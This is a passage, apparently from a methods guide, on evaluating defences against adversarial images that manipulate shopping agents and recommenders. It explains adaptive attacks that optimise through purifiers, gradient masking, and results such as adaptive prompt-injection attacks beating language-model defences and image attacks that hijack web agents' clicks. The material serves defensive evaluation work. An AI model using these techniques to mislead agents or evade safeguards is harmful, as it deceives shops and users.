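An attack that a defence normally stops may work again if the attacker takes the defence into account. For example, a seller who knows how a shop cleans photos can look for a picture that still misleads the recommender after cleaning. Yin and colleagues computed their attacked images without regard to the denoiser and then cleaned them, so this test does not cover such an attacker.

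### Held-out and adaptive attacks

A held-out attack is new to the defender. An *adaptive attack* is one built with knowledge of the defence under test, so here it is the attacker who has seen the other side's work. An attack can be either, both or neither, as these examples with a denoiser trained on PGD images show:

| | Attacker ignores the denoiser | Attacker knows the denoiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
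| Defender trained on this attack | PGD on the undefended recommender | PGD computed through the denoiser |
| Defender never used this attack | Warping chosen on the undefended recommender | Warping chosen to survive the denoiser |

Neither test can replace the other, because an adaptive attack with pixel noise leaves captions untested, and a held-out caption attack doesn't measure how the defence performs against the worst pixel noise.

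Any attack computed afresh on an adversarially trained model is already adaptive, but testers have to include purifiers and detectors in the attack deliberately.

### Why a defence can pass one test and fail the other

Let S(x) be the score an item gets with picture x, and let T be the purifier. An attacker who ignores the purifier looks for a perturbation δ that makes S(x + δ) large. The shop actually computes S(T(x + δ)), so an adaptive attacker maximises that instead.

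Suppose a simple purifier replaces two neighbouring pixel values with their average. The score rises by 5 for each unit added to the first pixel and falls by 3 for each unit added to the second. The budget is 8.

| | Change to the two pixels | Score gain, no purifier | Score gain, purifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attack | +8, −8 | 64 | 0 |
| Adaptive attack | +8, +8 | 16 | 16 |

The purifier's averaging cancels the ordinary attack. It would also cancel any held-out attack that pushed the two pixels equally far in opposite directions, so testing more such attacks wouldn't reveal the remaining weakness. Raising both pixels survives averaging, but it is a poor attack on the undefended system, and nobody would choose it without knowing about the purifier. The purifier does help, cutting the largest possible gain from 64 to 16, but the ordinary test shows a gain of zero.

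Many defences have failed against attackers who knew how they worked. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which studies defences for language models that answer from retrieved documents, reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods by optimising against whatever statistic each one measured. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defences with attacks tailored to each. The defence in *TriShieldRAG* itself could be evaded without such effort, because it relied almost entirely on a single indicator that an attacker who had read the specification could avoid triggering.

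Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same problem in 12 defences for language models. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that emphasise the user's instructions let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best on fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. These success rates don't apply to product photos because all the attacks use text, but tests of image defences that use only fixed attacks have the same weakness.

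### Steps that hide a weakness from the attack

Computing an attack through a purifier requires the purifier's gradient, which may be useless. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded result. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow even if harmful pictures exist nearby. An evaluator can compute the gradient with a smooth approximation of the rounding, then score the finished picture with real JPEG.

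Randomness causes a different problem. If a purifier adds fresh noise to every picture, the gradient from one run describes only that run, because the shop's next run will use different noise. The attack therefore has to work on average over many runs. The attacker in Yin and colleagues' test did not average over the possible sizes and positions of the resized image, so an adaptive attack could remove some of the benefit of random resizing.

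Attacking a diffusion purifier also takes a lot of computation because the purifier may run a large network hundreds of times per picture. Storing every intermediate result uses so much memory that evaluators have often approximated the gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes the exact gradient by recalculating intermediate results when needed, which exposed weaknesses that approximate gradients had missed. It also warns that the reported robustness of the same purifier can change substantially between random runs.

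An attack can also pursue the wrong goal. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines classifiers with extra "dummy" classes that absorb attacked images. A standard attack counts pushing an image into a dummy class as a success, although this does not harm the defender. A similar error could occur with a shop that removes flagged photos. An attack that only raises the item's score may end with a picture that the detector flags, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that no picture can both raise the item's rank and escape the detector. The adaptive attack should therefore aim for both.

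Comparing attacks made with and without access to the model can expose some of these failures. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), attacks without access should not succeed where attacks with full access fail. If they do, the defence is probably hiding its gradient.

### How AgenticPure tests purifiers

Lin and colleagues' AgenticPure, a November 2026 evaluation protocol for shopping agents, tests purifiers against uninformed and informed attackers. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. It sees a web-shop page with five product cards, each showing a photo, a price and a rating, and must choose the product named in the search box. The attacker alters the photo on one of the four wrong cards to make the agent choose that card. The measure is the agent's accuracy under attack.

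The budget is 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, eight times Seip and Hein's. The changes are visible, but two annotators identified the products in 200 altered photos at least as accurately as in clean ones.

The first attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence. Lin and colleagues represented this attacker with an *attack bank*, a fixed set of attacked images, made by several methods, that they used to score every defence. For each page, the bank holds five photos altered with smooth, low-frequency patterns and three *web-hardened* ones, optimised to survive the compression, rescaling, noise and blur that photos undergo on websites. On each page, they scored each defence on the image from the bank that harmed it most.

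A purifier can stop more attacks by destroying more of the picture, but this also makes the agent worse on clean pages. Lin and colleagues therefore compare defences at settings that cause similar drops in performance on clean pages. Their main purifier, DC-4, is a fast version of a published method called Divide-and-Conquer. It runs a diffusion network only four times and lowers performance on clean pages by 3.0 percentage points. For each low-compute transformation, such as JPEG, they choose the setting with the largest drop that does not exceed the diffusion purifier's. The chosen settings are JPEG at quality 60 (a drop of 3.0 points), three bits per colour value (3.0 points) and random noise with a standard deviation of 8 (2.5 points).

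Because a diffusion purifier is random, the agent may choose differently each time it sees the same page. The evaluator has to decide how to combine several runs, and this choice affects how much the defence lowers scores on clean inputs. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, DC-4 lowered the clean score by 10.8 points when Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of four runs and by 4.0 points when they took a vote among 20 runs. They treat the rule for combining runs as part of the defence and set it using clean inputs only.

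### Results against the fixed attack bank

A JPEG test on 126 TextVQA images shows how much the result depends on which attacks are in the bank. The budget was 8, and the first bank included an attack prepared for JPEG qualities from 60 to 95, where a lower quality means stronger compression. Lin and colleagues then added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95.

| Defence | Accuracy, first bank | Accuracy, with the added attack |
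| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG-20, differentiable | 70.6% | 58.5% |
| JPEG-20, standard | 66.9% | 57.1% |
| JPEG-30, standard | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| JPEG-50, standard | 47.9% | 47.1% |

The differentiable version of JPEG replaces rounding with a step that passes gradients on, and Lin and colleagues also used it to prepare the attacks. The drop is similar with standard JPEG, so the result doesn't depend on using the differentiable version. At quality 50, close to the range the first bank already covered, the extra attack made almost no difference.

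The added attack was prepared for a wide range of qualities, not tuned to quality 20 in particular, and it still lowered accuracy by about 12 points. A seller could therefore weaken this defence without knowing the shop's exact setting.

On the 60 web-shop pages, the undefended agent chose the attacker's product on 43 when it faced the whole bank of attacks, so its accuracy was at most 28.3%. DC-4 kept 85.0% accuracy against the three web-hardened attacks, while the matched low-compute transformations kept at most 40.0%. With only 60 pages, this 45-point gap has a 95% interval from 30.8 to 55.8 points. DC-4's advantage doesn't depend much on exact matching, because even JPEG-10, the strongest low-compute setting tested, kept only 68.3% and lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points.

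DC-4's accuracy was 87.5% against the bank of all eight attacks, slightly higher than against a bank of only three of them. Adding attacks can't raise a defence's accuracy if it is always tested against the attack that lowers its accuracy most. Lin and colleagues probably chose that attack using one set of random runs and measured accuracy against it using another.

DC-4's protection came mainly from the amount of noise it adds to the whole page. It also uses an attention mask to add more noise to some regions, but removing the mask only lowered its accuracy from 87.5% to 84.2%, which is within the margin of error. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each picture needs. It kept 56.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount. A smooth perturbation looks like normal picture content to SSNI's estimator, so the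 estimate hardly rises under attack. Shrinking the page to 256 by 256 pixels, as the original Divide-and-Conquer method does, increased the loss of accuracy on clean pages from 3.0 to 16.5 points.

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a held-out set with new pages, photos and product classes. On 273 attacked pages, DC-4 kept 83.2% and the best matched transformation kept 44.0%. This is good evidence that the result holds for other products, but the set doesn't test unseen attacks, because the attack recipes were the same as before. They also tested a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with new attack images made from the same recipes. Against the web-hardened attacks in that test, DC-4 kept 78.3% and the low-compute transformations kept at most 28.3%.

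Two further tests on the original pages used other attacks. In the first, adding a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size left DC-4 at 86.7%, but the best matched transformation fell to 16.7%. The second used Seip and Hein's attack at its usual budget of 8. JPEG and blur kept 95.0% to 96.7% against it, compared with 28.3% to 31.7% against the web-hardened attacks, so an evaluator who had tested only Seip and Hein's attack would have thought JPEG almost perfect.

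All of these attacks add bounded pixel noise, so they don't show how DC-4 would handle a caption or a restyled photo.

### Results when the attacker knows the defence

The adaptive attacker in AgenticPure computes the perturbation through the defence, on the same page that Lin and colleagues use for scoring. The reported accuracy is the worst result from three perturbations: two new ones and the original one from the bank. The fixed-noise purifier in the table adds the same amount of noise everywhere. DC-4+ is a version of DC-4 that adds more noise outside the mask.

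| Defence | Pages | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed-noise purifier | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG-60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP, another diffusion purifier | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

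When the attacker knew the defence, JPEG-60 and DC-4 each lost about 30 points of accuracy, which was four-fifths of JPEG-60's accuracy under attack and about a third of DC-4's. Random noise did little better than JPEG-60, so randomness alone does not protect against an attacker who averages over it.

The adaptive test also revealed a large difference between DC-4 and DC-4+. DC-4+ was only 1.7 points better against the fixed bank, but 23.3 points better against the adaptive attacker. Because DC-4+ lost 2.3 points more than DC-4 on clean images, a shop that tested only against the fixed bank could easily have chosen DC-4, the weaker defence.

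Part of the drop may come from something other than knowledge of the defence, because the adaptive attack also searches for another 60 iterations, starting from a finished bank image, and is scored on the worst of three images instead of one. Running the same extra search against the undefended agent, then applying the defence, would show how much of the drop comes from searching longer.

### Checking the adaptive attack

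A defence's accuracy under an adaptive attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might lower it. Lin and colleagues checked in two ways whether their attack was working properly.

The convergence check extended the attack on 20 pages from 60 to 180 iterations and added a restart. Accuracy with the fixed-noise purifier fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the attack had not converged, and the purifier's 50.8% in the main test is probably too high. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%.

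That small change offers limited reassurance, because DC-4 started this check at 97.5% accuracy but scored 57.5% in the main adaptive test. Either the 20 pages were unusually easy to defend, or the check followed only one of the perturbations that make up the main score. In the second case, the check shows little about whether the attack that produced the 57.5% had converged. DC-4+ has no published convergence check. Its 80.8% is the score for which a check matters most, since stronger random noise could also make the attack harder to optimise.

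The gradient-masking check looks for one of the warning signs of a weak attack, accuracy that rises with the budget. Lin and colleagues attacked ten pages at several budgets:

| Budget | DC-4 | Fixed-noise purifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 24 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 128 | 30.0% | 35.0% |

DC-4's rise from 70% to 75% is a difference of half a page out of ten, so it may be chance. The sharp fall at a budget of 128 shows that attackers can still use the gradient to find harmful pictures, which rules out complete gradient masking. Partial masking could go unnoticed because the test covers ten pages and there is no published figure for a budget of 64, the one used in the main test.

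Other parts of the attack are more thorough. Lin and colleagues computed exact gradients through every run of the denoising network and needed an approximation only for JPEG. They also rescored the DC-4, DC-4+ and fixed-noise results with 32 fresh random runs, and the scores changed by at most 2.6 points.

### JPEG against PRAC

Seip and Hein ran a smaller adaptive test of JPEG with their own attack, PRAC, which draws the agent's attention to the attacker's photo. They measured how often each of four agents chose the attacker's product out of five. JPEG at quality 75 seemed to stop the attack until they included JPEG when computing the perturbation.

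| Agent's model | Clean photo | PRAC | PRAC, then JPEG | PRAC prepared for JPEG, then JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

On Qwen3-VL, JPEG reduced the attack's success almost to the rate for a clean photo, but adapting the attack to JPEG raised it back to 53.3%. Average success over the four agents rose from 22.6% to 41.3%. The adaptive attack recovered some, but less than half, of the lost success on every agent, so JPEG gave real protection in this test. JPEG did worse in AgenticPure because the attack there had a budget eight times as large and was computed on the same page used for scoring. PRAC, by contrast, has to work in any of the five positions and beside products the attacker can't predict.

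Seip and Hein doubt that JPEG compression is a practical defence, partly because it might stop an agent from reading small text. They didn't measure how much it lowers performance when there is no attack. Lin and colleagues found that JPEG at quality 75 lowered it by 4.0 points on their shop pages.

Blur also weakened PRAC considerably. Seip and Hein point out that an attacker could include blur in the computation too, but they ran the adaptive test only for JPEG.

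### The countermeasure tests of WebMirage

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (October 2026) tests its attack, WebMirage, against seven existing countermeasures. The attacker alters one image on a page, changing each pixel value by at most 16, and the attack succeeds when the browser clicks on the attacker's item.

| Countermeasure | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
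| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Blur | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Random noise up to 8 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise up to 16 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| WebSentinel (looks for injected text) | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency Check (compares image captions) | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard (judges how risky an action is) | 100.0% | 91.9% |

The attacker did not prepare for any of these countermeasures, so an informed attacker could do better. An adaptive test would add little for most of them, because a defence that lets through 80% or 90% of uninformed attacks has already failed. Adaptive tests are most useful for defences that pass the test against uninformed attacks.

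JPEG compression at the quality that nearly stopped PRAC left WebMirage with a 75.2% success rate. The two tests used different budgets, agents and attacks, so the results don't show which difference mattered. They suggest, though, that JPEG's performance against one attack is a poor guide to its performance against another.

Clean accuracy without a countermeasure is 100% because the test uses only tasks that the agent had completed correctly without an attack. If the agent's choices varied from run to run, a countermeasure could appear to lower accuracy when a rerun without it would have failed too. Blur and WebGuard both left accuracy at 100.0%, which suggests that the choices were stable.

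This paper also uses "adaptive" to mean a defence designed specifically against WebMirage. The defence gives the items on a page new random labels at every step. Attack success on retail tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 100% to 15.9%. The attack failed mostly because the agent could hardly use the new labels. Training an agent on random labels might fix this, but nobody knows whether the defence would still work.

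### CognitiveGuard

Qian proposes CognitiveGuard, a defence for agents that remember users' pictures. A diffusion purifier cleans each picture when the user uploads it. When the agent later uses a stored picture to plan a purchase, a second component deletes that picture from memory, runs the agent again and measures how much the plan changes. This component also uses a language model to judge, by majority vote, whether the picture is relevant to the plan.

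The stricter of Qian's two measures of attack success is the memory-attributed rate. It was 82.3% without a defence, 45.2% with a diffusion purifier alone and 8.3% with CognitiveGuard. Qian then let the attacker optimise against different parts of the defence.

| What the attacker takes into account | Attack success against CognitiveGuard |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.3% |
| The relevance check | 11.8% |
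| The comparison of plans | 12.3% |
| The purifier | 14.7% |
| All three | 18.4% |
| All three and the majority vote | 24.7% |

The breakdown for CognitiveGuard shows which knowledge helps an attacker most. Accounting for any one of the defence's three parts helps a little, and knowledge of the purifier helps most. Accounting for all three more than doubles the attacker's success rate. The 24.7% success rate, three times the ordinary result, is the one to compare with other fully adaptive tests. CognitiveGuard still prevents most of the attacks that would have succeeded without it.

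Qian reports no convergence check for these attacks, so a longer search might raise the 24.7%. The shop and its users are also simulated.

### Is full knowledge of the defence realistic?

*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), which re-examines a defence for image classifiers, argues that attackers rarely have full access to a defence, and that those who do may already control the whole system and so have no need to alter pictures. On this view, an adaptive test measures a danger that most shops don't face, since a seller can't normally inspect a shop's servers. The paper still tests full access, to show how the defence holds up in the most hostile case.

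*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* considers it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret. A fixed secret can also leak through the system's outputs. For example, if a defence adds the same hidden value to every output, an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. It is more reasonable to treat random numbers as secret when the defence draws new ones for each image. An adaptive test can then let the attacker know how the defence draws these numbers, but not which ones come next.

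Nasr and colleagues appeal to the principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Security researchers trace this principle to Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on cryptography. Nasr and colleagues extend it to computing power, and argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

An attacker can also succeed with partial knowledge of the defence, as in the JPEG test on TextVQA, where the attacker had prepared only for a range of qualities. Many purifiers use public diffusion models, so an attacker who guesses the type of defence can build a similar one. A seller can also upload several versions of a photo and watch how the item's rank changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* proposes a minimum that suits this situation. Any convincing threat model should let the attacker know the model's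 architecture and training algorithm and submit trial inputs, even if the exact weights stay secret.

The objection has some force when a shop wants to estimate its losses over the next few months. Most sellers won't compute gradients through a purifier, so accuracy against uninformed attackers may better predict their success. Comparing accuracy against informed and uninformed attackers shows how much a defence depends on secrecy, which matters because a purifier is harder to replace than a password. With JPEG-60, the agent's accuracy under attack would fall from 40.0% to 8.3% once sellers learned to prepare for it.

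## Combining the results into one judgement

A full evaluation gives each defence dozens of scores, covering several attack families, a range of budgets, and attackers with and without knowledge of the defence. The shop has to use these scores to decide which defence to install, if any. Different ways of summarising the scores can favour different defences, so an evaluator should choose how to summarise the scores before seeing them.

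### Average, worst attack, and worst attack for each item

Suppose a shop tests two defences, A and B, for its shopping agent. Each score is the share of shop pages on which the agent still chooses the right product.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average | Worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.635 | 0.20 |
| Defence B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.603 | 0.58 |

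A has the higher average score, but B does better on the worst attack. The average treats the four attacks as equally common. If attack 4 instead makes up a share w of all attacks and the other three are equally common, A's expected score is 0.78 − 0.58w and B's is 0.61 − 0.03w, so B is better when w is above about 31%. Sellers who learn that attack 4 works against A will switch to it, which could soon raise w above that threshold.

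A seller may also try all four attacks on a photo and upload the most harmful result. To measure this, Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends running every attack on every item, keeping the most harmful result for each item, and only then averaging over the items. For example, suppose there are two pictures and two attacks, and each attack fools the model on a different picture. Either attack alone succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who picks the better one for each picture succeeds every time.

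The scores of A and B aren't enough to calculate this per-item summary. If attacks 1 to 3 fool the agent only on pages where attack 4 does too, B keeps its score of 0.58. If they fool it on different pages, B could drop to zero, since its four failure rates add up to 159%. If the failures are independent, B scores 0.13 and A 0.09, and most of B's lead disappears. The evaluator therefore has to save the result for every page under every attack. For promotion attacks, the evaluator takes the highest hit rate that any attack achieves for each promoted item, then averages over the items. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the result for the worst single attack is often very close to the per-item result, but confirming this requires computing both.

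| Who uses the result | Summary they need |
| --- | --- |
| A shop forecasting losses from attacks it already sees | Average, weighted by how often each attack occurs |
| A shop whose sellers share a tool that applies one attack to every photo | Worst attack |
| A shop whose sellers can try several altered photos, or anyone judging a security claim | Worst attack for each item |
| A developer deciding what to fix | The separate scores |

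Goodfellow points out that attackers can't always choose the best attack for each item. They may have too little time, or the shop may ban accounts that seem to be trying out attacks. But a seller with a copy of the model can test manipulated images privately and upload only the one that works best.

An average over items can hide a few that are very easy to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes this objection to standard robustness tests, and treats a failure as more severe when a smaller perturbation causes it. In a recommender, the weak items may be new ones, whose scores depend entirely on their images. An evaluator should list the easiest items to promote and the smallest budget that worked for each.

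### The two rankings in MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) shows how far the average and the worst case can diverge. It tests 16 defended image classifiers on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack, including pixel noise, warping and recolouring, each at 20 strengths. Like UAR, its score compares a model's accuracy under each attack with that of a small network trained on that attack, and 100 means the two are equal. But the paper ranks the models twice, by their average score over the 180 combinations of attack and strength and by their lowest score.

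The highest average score was 67.76, and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Because the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, even the model with the best worst-case score had at most 3.3% accuracy under some attack, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%. That model had trained on perceptual attacks like those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and its clean accuracy was 72.5%. A different model had the best average score. It had trained on three kinds of pixel noise with extra data, and its clean accuracy was 88.9%. In a separate experiment, training a model for longer raised its average score but lowered its worst-case score, so the best time to stop training can depend on which score is used.

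The lowest of 180 values may come from one very strong attack setting that the shop's threat model excludes. An evaluator should fix the range of budgets first, then take the minimum within it. With few test images, the minimum also tends to be too low, because the lowest value often comes from an attack that did unusually well on its sample by chance.

Dai and colleagues also compute a stability constant, which measures how sharply accuracy changes between a training attack and a test attack of similar difficulty. The MultiRobustBench website recommends it only for comparing defences trained against the same attacks. Its leaderboards also show the percentage of test attacks that each model was trained against, which other evaluators could report too.

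### Rankings that change with the budget

Even the per-item worst case describes only one budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the ranking of classifiers under AutoAttack was unstable when they varied the budget ε. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places under L2 attacks, and on ImageNet all ten models moved at least two places under L∞ attacks.

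An alternative is to search with several attacks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image, and keep the smallest one found. For a recommender, "succeeds" could mean that the item enters the top 50 for at least 5% of users (these numbers are invented).

| Photo | Smallest ε, attack 1 | Smallest ε, attack 2 | Smallest ε, either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Chair | 12 | 5 | 5 |
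| Rug | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Vase | 20 | 14 | 14 |

At ε = 5, each attack succeeds on one photo, but together they succeed on two. The last column also gives the whole budget curve, with the defence protecting 75% of the photos at ε = 4, 50% at ε = 8 and none at ε = 14. Results can be combined this way only for attacks whose budgets are in the same units, so caption and sticker attacks need their own curves.

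Scionis and colleagues then rank each defence by its Defense Optimality Index, which measures the gap between its curve and the best score that any tested defence achieves at each budget. The index removes the need to choose one ε, but it includes budgets that a shop may not care about, and adding a new defence can change the scores of the old ones. A shop with a clear threat model is better off comparing the curves within its own range of budgets.

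### The gap between trained and held-out attacks

To test whether protection carries over, the evaluator compares results on trained and held-out attacks. The defended scores alone can mislead, because the attacks may differ in strength. A better measure is the share of lost performance that the defence recovers:

recovered share = (D_attack − U_attack) / (U_clean − U_attack)

U is the undefended system's score and D is the defended system's. In the invented example below, PGD lowers an undefended agent's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.30, and the defence raises it to 0.78. The recovered share of the lost accuracy is (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.48 / 0.60, or 80%.

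| Attack | Undefended | Defended | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | |
| PGD, trained | 0.30 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Warping, held out | 0.40 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Recolouring, held out | 0.86 | 0.84 | −50% |

Recolouring lowered the undefended agent's score by only 4 points, so it barely tests the defence. The higher defended score under recolouring is therefore not good evidence that the defence works better there than against the attack it trained on. The recovered share of −50% is also uninformative, because it comes from dividing −2 points by 4. An evaluator should set a minimum level of harm in advance, perhaps 10 points, and report only the raw scores for attacks that fall below it.

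The useful comparison is between PGD and warping, which differ by 60 percentage points. Part of that gap may exist because warping is hard for any defence to resist. The extra run described earlier, with every attack family in the training set, can show how large that part is.

For promotion attacks, the equivalent measure is

prevented share = 1 − (rise in hit rate with the defence) / (rise in hit rate without it)

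Lin and colleagues' purifier test shows the same problem in real data. When they rescaled and compressed the altered shop photos as a website might, the purifier DC-4 led the matched low-compute transformations by 22.5 points, half its 45-point lead without this step. Both leads are averages over all 60 pages, including those where the attack failed even without a defence. The attack fooled the undefended agent on 37 pages before the rescaling and compression, and on 31 afterwards. On those 31 pages, DC-4 kept 83.9% accuracy and the transformations at most 45.2%, a lead of 38.7 points.

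### Three held-out attacks are a small sample

Suppose a defence stops all three of its held-out attacks, each tested on 10,000 images. If a share p of all attacks would succeed and the evaluator had drawn three at random, the chance of all three failing would be (1 − p)³. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

If a defence stops all three attacks it is tested against, as many as 63% of attacks might still succeed, at 95% confidence. For a defence that stops all k attacks, this upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*.

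| Held-out attacks, all stopped | Share of attacks that might still succeed |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even these bounds are too optimistic, because published attacks are not a random sample. Researchers build on each other's methods and often target the same extractors, so three attacks may provide little more evidence than one. Real attackers also look for an attack that works instead of choosing one at random.

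Testing more images hardly helps. If each attack has its own n images, the standard error of the average over k attacks is roughly

√( σ²/k + s²/(k·n) )

where σ is the spread of the defence's true scores between attacks and s is the spread between images under one attack. Take σ = 0.30 and s = 0.50. With three attacks, going from 100 images each to 10,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.176 to 0.173. Nine attacks with 100 images each lower it to 0.101.

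Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same limit in leaderboards for AI agents. Each benchmark tested its models with only two or three scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and take actions). Adding any number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An evaluator can still make a precise claim about how well a defence stops the three attacks themselves. A claim that it stops unseen attacks needs the much wider interval, because it covers a population of attacks rather than a fixed set. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for test questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to *New Report*, a summary of their work by NIST, the US standards agency, accuracy on a fixed set of questions has narrower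 intervals than accuracy over all similar questions, and two models may differ clearly on the first but not on the second.

### Intervals, training runs and many comparisons

When two defences are tested on the same items, the evaluator should pair the results by item and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose the agent is right on 135 of 200 pages under both defences, on 15 only under defence A, and on 5 only under defence B. A's accuracy is then 5 percentage points higher. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95% interval from −3.7 to 13.7 points, which includes zero. The paired calculation uses only the 20 pages on which the defences differ and gives an interval from 0.7 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero.

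Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends intervals for paired differences, and cites a count showing that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the tested items, for fewer than 100 items. Lin and colleagues used them on 60 attacked pages, so those intervals may be somewhat off, but their held-out test had 273 pages, which is above that threshold.

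The evaluator should resample whole items, not single results. Results from eight attacks on one photo aren't independent, and neither are results from 30,000 users' lists if the test promotes only 100 items. If the claim is that a defence beats the best of several rivals, the evaluator has to pick the best rival again in each resample, as Lin and colleagues did. Otherwise the calculation leaves out the uncertainty about which rival is best.

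These intervals describe one trained defence, and retraining from a different random start may give a different result. The earlier advice to repeat one-step training and report every run therefore applies to any trained defence. Three runs, each tested with newly generated attacks, are too few to estimate the variation precisely, but they can reveal serious instability.

A large table of comparisons will contain some differences due to chance. With 40 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Lin and colleagues used Holm's correction for their held-out tests. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050,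 so all three differences count as significant. Choosing one main comparison in advance reduces the need for corrections.

### Comparison at equal clean cost

Comparing two defences at their published settings may only show that one developer accepted a larger drop in performance on clean images in return for more protection. In an invented example, purifier P looks better than Q at those settings, but loses its advantage when the evaluator reduces P's strength so that both cause the same drop.

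| | Clean cost | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P, published setting | 6 points | 75% |
| P, weaker setting | 2 points | 50% |
| Q, published setting | 2 points | 62% |

The evaluator should choose the matching settings on clean validation images and check the performance losses again on the test images. The match is only approximate when there are few clean images. For example, Lin and colleagues estimate that DC-4 loses 3.0 points on 200 clean pages, with an interval from −0.3 to 6.5. The evaluator should also use fair attack scores for rival defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a defence whose reported accuracy of 99% fell to 80% under later attacks, so comparisons with it should use 80%.

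A shop also has to decide whether any defence is worth the accuracy it loses on clean pages. If a defence lowers accuracy by c points on clean pages and raises it by g points on attacked ones, it improves average accuracy only when the share of attacked pages exceeds c / (c + g). With c = 3 and g = 50, that threshold is 5.7%, so if only one page in 1,000 contains an attack, the defence causes more wrong choices than it prevents. It may still be worthwhile if a manipulated choice does more harm than an ordinary mistake, or if removing the defence would attract more attackers.

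### What a report should state

The checklist below draws partly on *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on such a list, so a reviewer still has to think about how the defence being tested might fail.

| Topic | What the report should state |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Whether the defence should resist new images, stronger settings, new objectives or new attack families |
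| Attacker | Aim, knowledge of the system and the defence, images the attacker may change, and whether changes enter at the pixels or the features |
| Measure | Its definition, its value before and after each attack, and whether the ranking covers the full catalogue |
| Attacks | Family, objective, budget, step size, iterations and restarts for each |
| Split | Families and items in training, validation and test, the full range of training strengths, and the data behind every setting and threshold |
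| Undefended system | Its score on clean images and under every attack |
| Defended system | Its score for each family, with the recovered or prevented share where the attack does real harm |
| Summary | Average and its weights, worst attack, and worst attack for each item, with the main one chosen in advance |
| Weak spots | The items that were easiest to attack and the smallest budget that worked |
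| Strength of the attacks | Budget curves, a check with twice the iterations, and a second kind of search |
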